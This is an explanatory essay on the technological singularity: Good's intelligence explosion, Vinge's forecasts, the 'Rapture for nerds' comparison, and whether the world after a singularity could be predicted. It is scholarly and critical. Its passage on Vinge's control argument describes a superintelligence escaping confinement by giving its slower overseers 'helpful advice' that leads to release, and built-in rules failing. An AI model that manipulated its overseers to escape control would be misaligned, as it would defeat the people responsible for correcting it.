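# Whether a Technological Singularity Would Lead to Utopia, and What Other Futures Might Follow It

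## What a technological singularity is and what would count as a rapture

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change faster than people can follow or direct it. Most writers mean artificial intelligence, though some also include people with enhanced brains, or networks of people and computers that think better together than any person does alone. Some of those who expect a singularity hope it will end death, scarcity and suffering for everyone. Critics have mocked that hope as "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Neither "singularity" nor "rapture" has a settled meaning, and whether a rapture is the most probable outcome depends partly on how the two words are defined.

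### Good's intelligence explosion

Discussions of a technological singularity usually start with a short passage by the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make.

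*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) ends its quotation of the passage there, but Good's sentence continues. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes it in full, and the promise holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not take this condition as a reason to wait. He opened his paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, though nobody did.

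The argument also requires each round of improvement to stay easy enough for the machines from the previous round. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in 1998, arguing that designers make the easy improvements first. Computers had made engineers far more capable over several decades, but chips had kept improving at the same steady rate because the design work had also become harder.

Sandberg sets out what is at stake with an equation that economists have used for the growth of knowledge:

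$$X'(t) = gX(t)^{\phi}$$

Here $X$ is the stock of knowledge, $g$ is a constant, and $\phi$ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If $\phi$ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If $\phi$ is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If $\phi$ is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and $X$ reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, if $\phi = 2$ and the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that takes two and a half, and $X$ reaches infinity after twenty years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

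Some economists have ruled out values above 1 because nobody can have infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks they dismiss these values too quickly, since an equation can describe growth well for a while and stop applying before it reaches infinity, when a factor it leaves out, such as limited materials or energy or a shortage of new facts to discover, slows growth. He adds that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. So the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how far rapid growth would go before it levelled off.

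### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

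Vinge's essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, lists four routes to a singularity. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that the routes through human beings were easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped they would be safer, but gave up that hope because millions of years of deadly competition shaped human beings, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

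All the routes but the biological one depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge extrapolated from that trend to forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The trend was better established than the forecast, which also depended on how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware would level off, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress.

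Vinge argued that the human era would end partly because of speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would, he argued, be as different from people as people are from other animals. Progress would continue, but people would no longer drive it.

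The rest of Vinge's case is about control. He expected bans to fail because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a country outlawing them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also doubted that a machine could be confined. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that led to release. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would prefer an unrestricted version. The confinement argument, however, depends on the machine wanting to get out. Vinge supports that assumption mainly by analogy, remarking that people are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Whether a machine's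 aims would conflict with those of its makers is a separate and important question.

Five years later, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points in *Singularity*. Superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither point implies that the result would be good or bad.

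### The claims that the word bundles

Vinge wrote those two points during a debate that Hanson organised, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that different writers, and sometimes the same writer on different days, used the word for different things. He separated three claims: verticality, that technical progress will become extremely fast; superintelligence, that there will be an intellect which greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field; and unpredictability, that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

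Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence turned out true and unpredictability false, people should say that there was no singularity or that there was one Vinge had misdescribed. He considered the question purely verbal but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

Each of the three claims can be false while another is true. Engineers might learn to assemble products atom by atom without any mind smarter than a human ever appearing. Bostrom expected progress in that world to be very fast by present standards, but he would not have called it a singularity. If a superintelligence needed its own power station and took a year to answer a question, the pace of life outside would hardly change. And if the makers of a fast and capable superintelligence succeeded in giving it their own values, anyone who knew what they wanted could predict something useful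 about the world it would build. The claim of unpredictability would then be false, while the other two would be true.

In the same year, Sandberg divided the concept differently, into the Transcension, in which people change into something entirely different by enhancing themselves or moving their minds into computers; the Inflexion Point, at which an S-shaped curve of progress starts to level off; and the Prediction Horizon, the date beyond which people today can foresee little. These three are harder to reconcile than Bostrom's. Progress slows after an inflexion point, whereas people expect a singularity to bring runaway progress. A prediction horizon depends on the observer, so it recedes as observers learn more, and it could exist even if no mind ever surpassed the human one.

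By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and a merger of humanity into a larger organism. He found three main groups (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) and credited Bostrom with noticing them first. He added that a singularity might be confined to one project or spread across the whole economy, and that it might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life, or history.

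A person can agree with Vinge about what machines might eventually become and still reject his claims about how fast they would get there. In a posting to the 1998 debate, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson observed that many people accept superhuman minds as a possibility over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that this change would take only a few years, and Hanson thought Vinge had given no real analysis to support it.

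The definition combines superintelligence with change too fast for people to follow as it happens. It does not require consciousness, although Vinge talks of computers that are awake. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine can reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious, much as a chess program pursues a win. The definition also leaves open whether people could have predicted anything useful beforehand, because if a singularity were unpredictable by definition, nobody could argue that it would probably bring utopia, or that it probably would not. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the supposed event in similarly neutral terms, as a discontinuity in history beyond which human fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents.

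### Four marks of a rapture

Calling the hoped-for outcome a rapture claims more than that things would turn out well. An outcome deserves the name if it has four marks:

- It is very good for the people it reaches. They live free of death, of scarcity and of any suffering that they do not want.
- It reaches nearly everyone alive when the singularity begins. It therefore has to come soon, since a cure for ageing that takes sixty years to arrive is of no use to people who were already old.
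- It lasts.
- It follows from the event without further political or moral work. People have to build the machine, but they do not also have to choose its goals wisely, fight over who shares in its output, or restrain whoever owns it.

The last mark most clearly distinguishes a rapture from other happy endings, and many people who took the singularity seriously never believed in it. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on risks from advanced AI, said it did not see its job as predicting whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. Its staff reasoned that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying to intervene.

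Vinge's own best case also falls short of a rapture. If people could tailor the singularity, he would ask for them to become their own successors, with very good lives that last as long as the universe could support. Those who chose to stay as they were would receive "benign treatment," though this might be no more than the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He compared humanity to someone about to set off an avalanche, who can influence its path but may not know which nudge is right.

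A future that is merely good on balance falls far short of a rapture. The industrial revolution was good on balance by most accounts, since it made later generations far richer and healthier than their ancestors. But it did little for many of the people who lived through its first decades, and its benefits spread as widely as they did partly because of factory laws, trade unions and public sewers. A singularity could follow the same course on a larger scale, with cures for most diseases and great wealth arriving unevenly and after long quarrels, while people still die. Most people would probably prefer that future to the present, even though it would have none of the four marks in full.

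A rapture requires all four marks, so its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that each mark has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In that case, a rapture would be less likely than not, but it could still be the most probable single outcome if the remaining 59 per cent were split among many different worlds. Whether it is the most probable outcome therefore depends on how finely one divides the alternatives.

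The probability in question is also conditional on a singularity happening. Suppose one person gives a singularity a 10 per cent chance, and a rapture a 90 per cent chance if it happens, while another gives a singularity a 90 per cent chance and a rapture a 10 per cent chance if it happens. Both put the overall chance of a rapture through a singularity at 9 per cent, but they disagree almost completely about what a singularity would be like. Doubts about whether machines will ever surpass people, or about Vinge's dates, lower the probability of a singularity but don't change the probability of a rapture if one happens. How a singularity arrives could affect that second probability, since a sudden takeoff inside one laboratory and a slow one across the world economy could easily lead to different outcomes.

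How near a singularity appears in late 2026 depends largely on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, write that the automation of this research "has only just begun". They think it plausible that a partial form of the loop is already running, in which AI models create or improve training data for their successors. They also estimate the yearly growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Much of that growth depends on how much money people decide to spend each year, so the figure is poor evidence for a self-sustaining loop. *From AGI to ASI* lists striking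 results, such as a proof by an OpenAI system concerning the equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, but proving theorems does not in itself improve the next AI system. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth with $\phi$ above 1 a strong assumption. They expect friction to bend the curve into an S at some point, but say that the location of that point is unknown.

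## Does the likeness to the religious Rapture count against the forecast?

People who joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" are usually also arguing that the forecast restates an old religious hope in technical terms, and that it deserves about as much belief as a preacher's date for the end of the world. Whether they are right depends on how alike the two are and on what such a likeness can prove.

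### The Christian Rapture

Christians disagree about how the world will end, and official church teaching gives few details. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which later shaped the *Left Behind* novels, gives one of the most detailed and influential popular accounts in the United States. In Lindsey's account, as Ronald Cole-Turner summarizes it in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Jesus takes everyone who believes in him up from the earth, almost without warning, and gives them new bodies that do not age, decay or feel pain. Everyone else stays behind for seven years of "Tribulation". A ruler called the Antichrist brings peace and prosperity at first, then declares himself God. All-out war follows, which Lindsey expected to be nuclear. Christ then returns, destroys his enemies and rules over a thousand years of peace, in which even the animals stop eating one another.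 After a last rebellion, he takes the universe apart, down to its atoms, and makes a new one for people without sin.

Lindsey's Rapture therefore rescues a minority and begins the worst years in history for everyone else, so a singularity that resembled it would not be a utopia for all. Enthusiasts hope for a singularity closer to Lindsey's thousand years of peace, or to the teaching of Rob Bell, an evangelical writer who doubts that a loving God made billions of people expecting to send them to hell.

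### The nerds in MacLeod's novel

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" comes from *The Cassini Division*, Ken MacLeod's 1998 science fiction novel. Shalizi (1999) reviewed the novel in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* and used the phrase to explain "Singularity". People often quote it as a put-down, but Sullivan (2005) pointed out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that the nerds in MacLeod's story turn out to be right, since the Rapture they hoped for does happen and their uploaded minds are conscious.

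The plot supports Sullivan's view of consciousness. In Hanson's summary (*MacLeod's Cassini Division*, 2000), the heroine comes from a socialist society that regards uploads (human minds copied into computers) as machines with no inner life worth considering. Then someone uploads her for a while, and she realises she was wrong.

The rest of the story offers little comfort to people who hope for a good outcome. The nerds seize resources by force, kill many of their opponents and upload others to serve as slaves. They go to Jupiter, grow into creatures that each have the capacity of a million minds, lose themselves in virtual reality and broadcast viruses that wreck every computer on Earth. Sullivan added in a later message that the original nerds went mad, and that the reasonable minds whom the humans meet on Jupiter are their descendants. In the story, the humans kill all of these descendants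 anyway. Shalizi could not decide whether the heroine was the saviour of the human race, its biggest mass murderer, or both.

Hanson concluded that MacLeod accepts the technology but objects to the people. On that reading, uploading works as its advocates expect, but their selfishness ruins them. So the book that the phrase comes from treats the event as real and the outcome as bad, a combination often missing from the debate over whether the singularity is "just religion". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used the phrase as the title of a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Singler uses the novel as her example of science fiction in which religion survives, in parody, as a leftover from humanity's past.

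### How close the likeness is

Two scholars have compared the forecasts with religious teaching in detail. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a few others. He calls their shared outlook "Apocalyptic AI" and finds in it four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing.

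| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A world split in two | Good against evil | The valuable mind against the body that holds it back |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of all evil | Cyberspace, where machines and uploaded minds live |
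| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies at first, and later virtual ones |

Both groups also believe the change is certain, the ancients because God has planned it and the moderns because evolution and technology lead to it. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect a resurrection, in which powerful computers simulate the dead so closely that the copies are as good as the originals.

Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. In Shinto, made things can have spiritual power, as trees and rivers do, so a robot can join the existing sacred order without overthrowing it. The contrast is decent evidence that religious background affects what people expect from machines. It is much weaker evidence about what the machines will be able to do, which Geraci leaves open. He wants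 readers to notice the religious content of these books because the books influence funding and public debate, whether or not their predictions come true.

Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Lindsey, Bell and a third evangelical writer, Rick Warren. He finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the great changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil also speculates that civilisations which have filled their part of the cosmos with intelligence might create a new universe and leave this one, which reminds Cole-Turner of Lindsey's believers rising into the sky.

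Lindsey and Kurzweil differ over who brings about the change. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning and needs no help, and people play almost no part. In Kurzweil's account, people build the technology that starts the process, and a godlike intelligence appears late, as its product. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because the human role also shrinks in Kurzweil's account once machines surpass people. He places Kurzweil's confidence that intelligence will turn out to be good nearer to Bell and Warren. He places Vinge, who thought that superhuman minds might or might not be benevolent, nearer to Lindsey.

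### The debunking argument

Neither scholar claims that the likeness makes the forecast false. Others have come closer to claiming it. An essay in The Kenyon Review suggests that the idea of the singularity is valuable mainly, and perhaps only, as an expression of an age's hopes and anxieties. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The forecast that a singularity will end death and suffering has the structure of a religious hope.
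2. Beliefs with that structure usually come from wishes and not from evidence.
3. So the forecast deserves little credence.

Some singularity forecasts share the Rapture's structure, but others don't. The lawyer Wesley J. Smith (2011) listed likenesses including a specific moment, a new age, the defeat of death and a final state of peace. A version of the list in First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* includes immortal bodies. (Smith was mostly defending Christians against transhumanists who laughed at the Rapture while, in his view, believing something similar.) Most of these items fit Kurzweil's forecast. But Good's argument about machines that design better machines includes neither new bodies nor a final peace, and Vinge feared the event he predicted. Some items on the list are also too broad to distinguish religion from other things. Smith argues that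 belief in the singularity counts as faith under the biblical definition, which speaks of things hoped for and things not seen. Every forecast, even one about the weather, concerns things not seen, so only the part about hope counts against the singularity forecast.

There is good evidence that hope has influenced forecasts of a singularity. *Waiting for the Rapture*, a June 2008 editorial in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, complained that forecasters predict fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves might live forever. Some participants in the 1998 debate that Hanson organised were frank about their motives. The novelist David Brin listed earlier technical dreams of salvation, from eugenics to nuclear power too cheap to meter, but said he still thought a singularity highly likely because the alternative was too awful to accept. He meant that weapons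 of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save everyone. He was offering a reason to want a singularity as a reason to expect one. Vinge replied that he himself had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

Wishful thinking does not explain every forecast of a near Singularity, though. Vinge's dates were as near as anyone's, and he expected the human era to end, an outcome few people would wish for. Emotion can also influence sceptics. The IEEE Spectrum editorial answered Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely with "we all know it's wrong", although it went on to give better reasons, chiefly how little anyone understands about how brains produce consciousness. It also accepted that engineers would eventually build a conscious machine. *The Singularity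 Is Far*, a sceptical essay, openly admits that its author is as coloured by emotion as Kurzweil, and concludes that both sides should give reasons that other people could refute.

Even if wishes produced the forecast entirely, it would not follow that the forecast is false. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. A short calculation shows what a wishful origin does establish. Let $T$ be the claim that the good outcome will come, and $F$ the fact that enthusiasts forecast it. Bayes' rule gives

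$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\neg T \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

If enthusiasts would make the forecast whether or not it was true, $P(F \mid T)$ and $P(F \mid \neg T)$ are equal, and their ratio is 1. Someone who gave the good outcome a 20 per cent chance on other grounds should still give it 20 per cent. To justify a lower figure, the debunker would need to show that people are more likely to make such forecasts when the forecasts are false than when they are true.

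The debunker would do better to ask where the 20 per cent came from. Someone with no other grounds for an estimate should start from the record of similar forecasts, which is dismal. Micah Redding, in *A Better Apocalypse*, recalls Albert Schweitzer's view that the history of Christianity is a history of disappointed hopes for the end, in which preachers repeatedly led people into the wilderness to wait for it. Brin's list of secular dreams is a closer match, and it is not encouraging either. How much this record should count depends on how good the other grounds are. Those grounds may be weaker than they appear to the people who collected them, because wishes may have influenced which arguments they looked for.

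### Where the likeness breaks down

Defenders of the forecast can point out that predictions of doom have the same structure. Lindsey's story includes both catastrophe and paradise, and a forecast that AI will soon kill everyone also describes a sudden, final event that a few people see coming while others scoff. Anyone who dismisses the hopeful forecast because of its form has to dismiss the frightening one too, which leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the likeness favours any outcomes, it may be those in between, because people raised on a story with two destinations could easily sort the worlds after a singularity into heavens and hells and forget the mixed and merely strange ones.

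A singularity also has a proposed mechanism. Redding observes that the ends of the world that prophets announced did not arise from anything in ordinary history, such as social, economic or ecological changes. An intelligence explosion would arise from engineering, and researchers can check whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Lindsey did tie his forecast to worldly events, counting from the founding of Israel in 1948, but he treated those events as signs of what God would do, not as the cause.

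The mechanism in this reply explains how machines might become extremely capable, but not why they would then give everyone a good life, which a utopia requires. Geraci reports one explanation from Moravec, that antisocial software would sell poorly and manufacturers would therefore stop making it. But manufacturers would lose sales only over faults that buyers notice and care about, and a program that benefited its buyer at a stranger's expense might sell very well. The likeness to religion therefore counts more against the claim that a singularity would be wonderful than against the claim that there will be one.

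The Rapture and the singularity also differ in the role belief plays. Lindsey's believers are saved because they believe, whereas a machine that cured ageing would presumably cure doubters too. Some enthusiasts have blurred this difference. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to message friends or strangers about the singularity at 20:45 on the first of every month, to bring the event sooner by raising awareness of it. Most AI research, however, does not depend on anyone believing in a paradise.

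The other difference is that human choices could change the result. *technological singularity as religious* (2011), a blog post by a religious writer, distinguishes blind faith that all will be well from a practical faith that people can bring about a good outcome if they work to reduce the risks. The writer rejects blind faith but denies that it is any more religious than practical faith. If so, whether a forecast of utopia is religious matters less than whether the forecaster thinks people must still act to bring utopia about.

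### Inevitability and fixed dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young enthusiast, thought the outcome was more or less settled. In his contribution to the 1998 debate, he wrote that the singularity would really happen, that a species could avoid it only by destroying itself first, and that it was a good thing. He used "Techno-Rapture", without irony, as a name for the final stage.

Yudkowsky argued that the singularity would be good because superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, more likely to be motivated by it, and better able to bring it about. This assumes that moral questions have true answers which intelligence can find, and he admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary. He also did not promise people a happy future. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and wrote that if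 the new minds exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, once upgraded, would agree.

Vinge answered that these comments resonated strongly with him emotionally, and that knowing his own bias should make him very careful about the conclusions. He noticed that Yudkowsky had claimed both that the singularity is good and that it is nearly inevitable. He wrote that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true, but that sometimes both claims are true. He recommended watching events, comparing them with the scenarios people had imagined, and taking part as constructively as possible.

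Vinge's warning is more useful than the debunking argument because it identifies a specific fault. Joining a cause that is both good and certain to win is pleasant and requires no hard choices, so people will find such a cause persuasive even when there is little evidence that it is good or that it will win. Kurzweil's version has the same appeal. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats an exponential trend in technology as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and puts it in 2045. A trend cannot prove that, because growth that looks exponential for decades can still level off.

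The predicted year is no better founded. Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* appeared on 21 May 2011, the day for which the preacher Harold Camping had announced the Rapture, and asked whether predicting a near singularity was any different. Lindsey had been a little more cautious than Camping, saying he thought that everything could take place within forty years or so of 1948. Technical forecasters have data, but the data allow a very wide range of dates. If computing power doubles every two years, the ten-billion-fold shortfall that the minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop thought possible would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years, to close, whereas the majority's estimates began at ten years. Disagreement over the size of the shortfall alone spread the date from 2002 to 2058, and that range doesn't include the time needed to write the software.

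## Can the world after a singularity be predicted or understood?

Anyone who forecasts utopia or disaster assumes that people can know something useful in advance about the world after a singularity. The unpredictability claim is that they cannot. People usually trace this claim to Vinge, although he came to defend a milder version than many of his readers did.

### The wall and the goldfish

A character much cleverer than the author would have ideas that the author could not think of. Vinge ran into this problem as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, opens with a passage in which he recalls that he never wrote the important sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first person with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell answered, "Sorry—you can't write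 this story. Neither can anyone else."

By 1993 Vinge believed that every writer who tried to work out in detail what technology would do felt "an opaque wall across the future". These writers had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

The world after a singularity would be hard to predict or understand if its minds differed from ours in kind, not just in speed. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge thought that good and evil, as people understand them, depend on minds being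 separate and lasting, with limited communication between them, so those ideas might not fit such a world. If he was right, judging that world would be harder than predicting it, because nobody could say whether everyone in it was living well without first deciding what counts as an individual.

Elsewhere he compared people trying to understand posthumans, the minds that would succeed humans, to goldfish trying to understand people. He did not hold firmly to this comparison. In the mailing-list exchange of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he guessed that the change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, then added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee can anticipate a good deal of what its keepers will do, far more than a goldfish can.

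### Replies to Vinge

Hanson objected that the comparison treats understanding as a series of levels, with each creature unable to understand anything far above its own. He thought there had been one large step, when human ancestors acquired general language and became able to describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Goldfish don't understand people because they lack abstract ideas, which people already have. Even if the best account of posthuman minds needed new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to people. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a lot about within a few years of taking the idea seriously.

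Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, argued that even animals predict people better than the comparison implies. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and some people who approach it do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people throughout history. An insect's instincts contain a crude model of the world that is accurate about the few human habits that matter to the insect. People might likewise foresee a few important things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Finney's examples probably make this seem somewhat easier than it would be, though, because insects acquired their instincts over many generations of contact with large animals, whereas people would meet posthumans for the first time.

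Hanson's argument covers what people can understand, but not how long it takes them. Suppose machines produced enough new ideas every day to take a good student a year to master. After one year the student would be 364 years behind, even if they could understand each idea. Several hundred students could divide the work, as scientists do now, but none of them would understand all of it. So people could lose track of events even if Hanson is right that there is no wall.

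Bostrom replied that knowing little about the world after a singularity is different from being unable ever to find out about it. If people could never find out, they would have no reason to try to steer the event, since they could not tell which actions would improve the result. Sandberg had complained that discussions kept stopping at the claim that the future was unknowable, just as believers stop at "It is the Will of God".

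The claim that the future is unknowable could be true even if it means that steering is hopeless. But some people who make the claim contradict themselves. Vinge assumed, in his comparison with an avalanche, that some nudges are better than others. Enthusiasts who promise utopia and then answer objections by saying that the future is unknowable are in a worse position, because that answer also undermines their promise.

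Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinary intuition. A vast number of simpler processes would sift and connect information, while the part that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a human being. People might then understand the mind's choices in outline without being able to retrace how it reached them. Vinge called such a mind "qualitatively less understandable", and Hanson found it hard to object much to that phrase. Vinge also thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death, which suggests he believed such speculation could be useful.

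### Moves, results, explanations and experiences

Part of the disagreement comes from running together several things that people might fail to know about a superintelligence:

- its moves, meaning the particular actions it will take;
- the result, meaning the state of the world that those actions will bring about;
- the explanation, meaning why the actions work;
- the experience, meaning what it is like to be such a mind, or to live in the world it makes.

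Chess illustrates the difference between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their outcome. A beginner playing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot foresee its moves. If she could, she could play the moves she expected from Deep Blue and so play as well as it does. She can, however, be almost certain that she will lose. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty": as an agent becomes more capable, people grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

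The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the claim about moves into a proof by contradiction. If a person could always predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is more intelligent. The proof holds only if the person works unaided, since anyone with a second copy of the program could run it to see what it would do. It rules out exact and consistent prediction of particular actions, even when people know the system's final goals. This is a sound reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that results are unpredictable.

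The engineers who build a superhuman machine are in the same position as the beginner. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that whoever approves the design of a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe or do. They can only reason about the design in general terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they concluded that its search would steer towards winning.

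Arbital uses an imaginary chess opponent to show that a player's beliefs about each move do not determine her beliefs about who will win. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a beginner has no idea which it will choose, she gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. She has the same expectations about either program's next move, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

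She should also react to surprises in opposite ways. Suppose that she expected move $x$ and her opponent plays the odd-looking move $z$. Against RandomBlue this is good news, because chance has probably produced a blunder. Deep Blue, however, plays whichever move has the highest expected value, $EU$, by its own calculation, so she can infer that it found

$$EU(z) > EU(x)$$

The move that looked poor to her is probably better than the best one she could see, and she should expect to lose sooner.

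After the game, a stronger player might show her why $z$ worked. Following a winning line is easier than finding one, so she may then understand what she could not explain during play. She still will not know how a chessboard looks to a grandmaster. Her forecast of the result does not depend on understanding the move or seeing the board as a grandmaster does.

However, chess makes results look easier to predict than they are, because the beginner knows what counts as winning. *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday parallel, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, but she knows where the car will end up. She knows this only because they have agreed on the destination. The beginner's prediction that she will lose to Deep Blue also depends on the gap in ability, since nobody could predict the winner if two copies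 of Deep Blue played each other.

Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a beginner playing a chess program cannot imagine everything it might do within the game but knows that it won't knock over the board. Someone facing a superintelligence that acts in the wider world would know much less about the limits of what it could do.

### What people could still predict

The writer Damien Broderick suggested in 1998 that perhaps none of the lessons of history would be a useful guide after a singularity, except game theory and the laws of physics. Physics gives the firmest predictions. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so events on Earth could not affect it for over four years, or the Andromeda galaxy for about 2.5 million years. Vinge once suggested that a world after the singularity could attain any goal that people can state and whose success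 they can measure, but he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

Some limits on prediction come from missing information, which intelligence cannot replace. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that even someone who knew a pinball's starting position to the width of an atom could not predict its path to within a centimetre for as many as twelve bounces. Every bounce enlarges the error. If each one multiplied it by five, twelve would multiply it by about 240 million, enough to turn the width of an atom into more than two centimetres. Measuring the starting position a hundred times more precisely would add only about three more predictable bounces. A clever player could still influence the ball by tilting the table, and steering a system often works even when predicting it fails.

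Physical limits are nearly certain, but they settle few of the questions that people care about. Genewein and colleagues list many of them, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and conclude that it is hard to deduce from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. They again use chess as an example. No computer could search every possible game, so even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, but programs play superbly without such a search. To rule out an achievement in practice, theorists would have to show that the problem has no good approximate solution, and they know far less about that.

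Experiments happen in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, so a utopia might not arrive as quickly as some hope. A machine might design a promising treatment for ageing in an afternoon, but without a good enough simulation of the human body, testing whether the treatment adds twenty healthy years to a life could take many years.

Goals are another basis for prediction, and some predictions hold even when the goals are unknown. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. Arbital makes a similar point about an imaginary alien machine. Someone who found efficient power cables inside it could infer that it was built to do something, without knowing what. Such inferences reveal little about whether people would welcome the machine's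 purpose.

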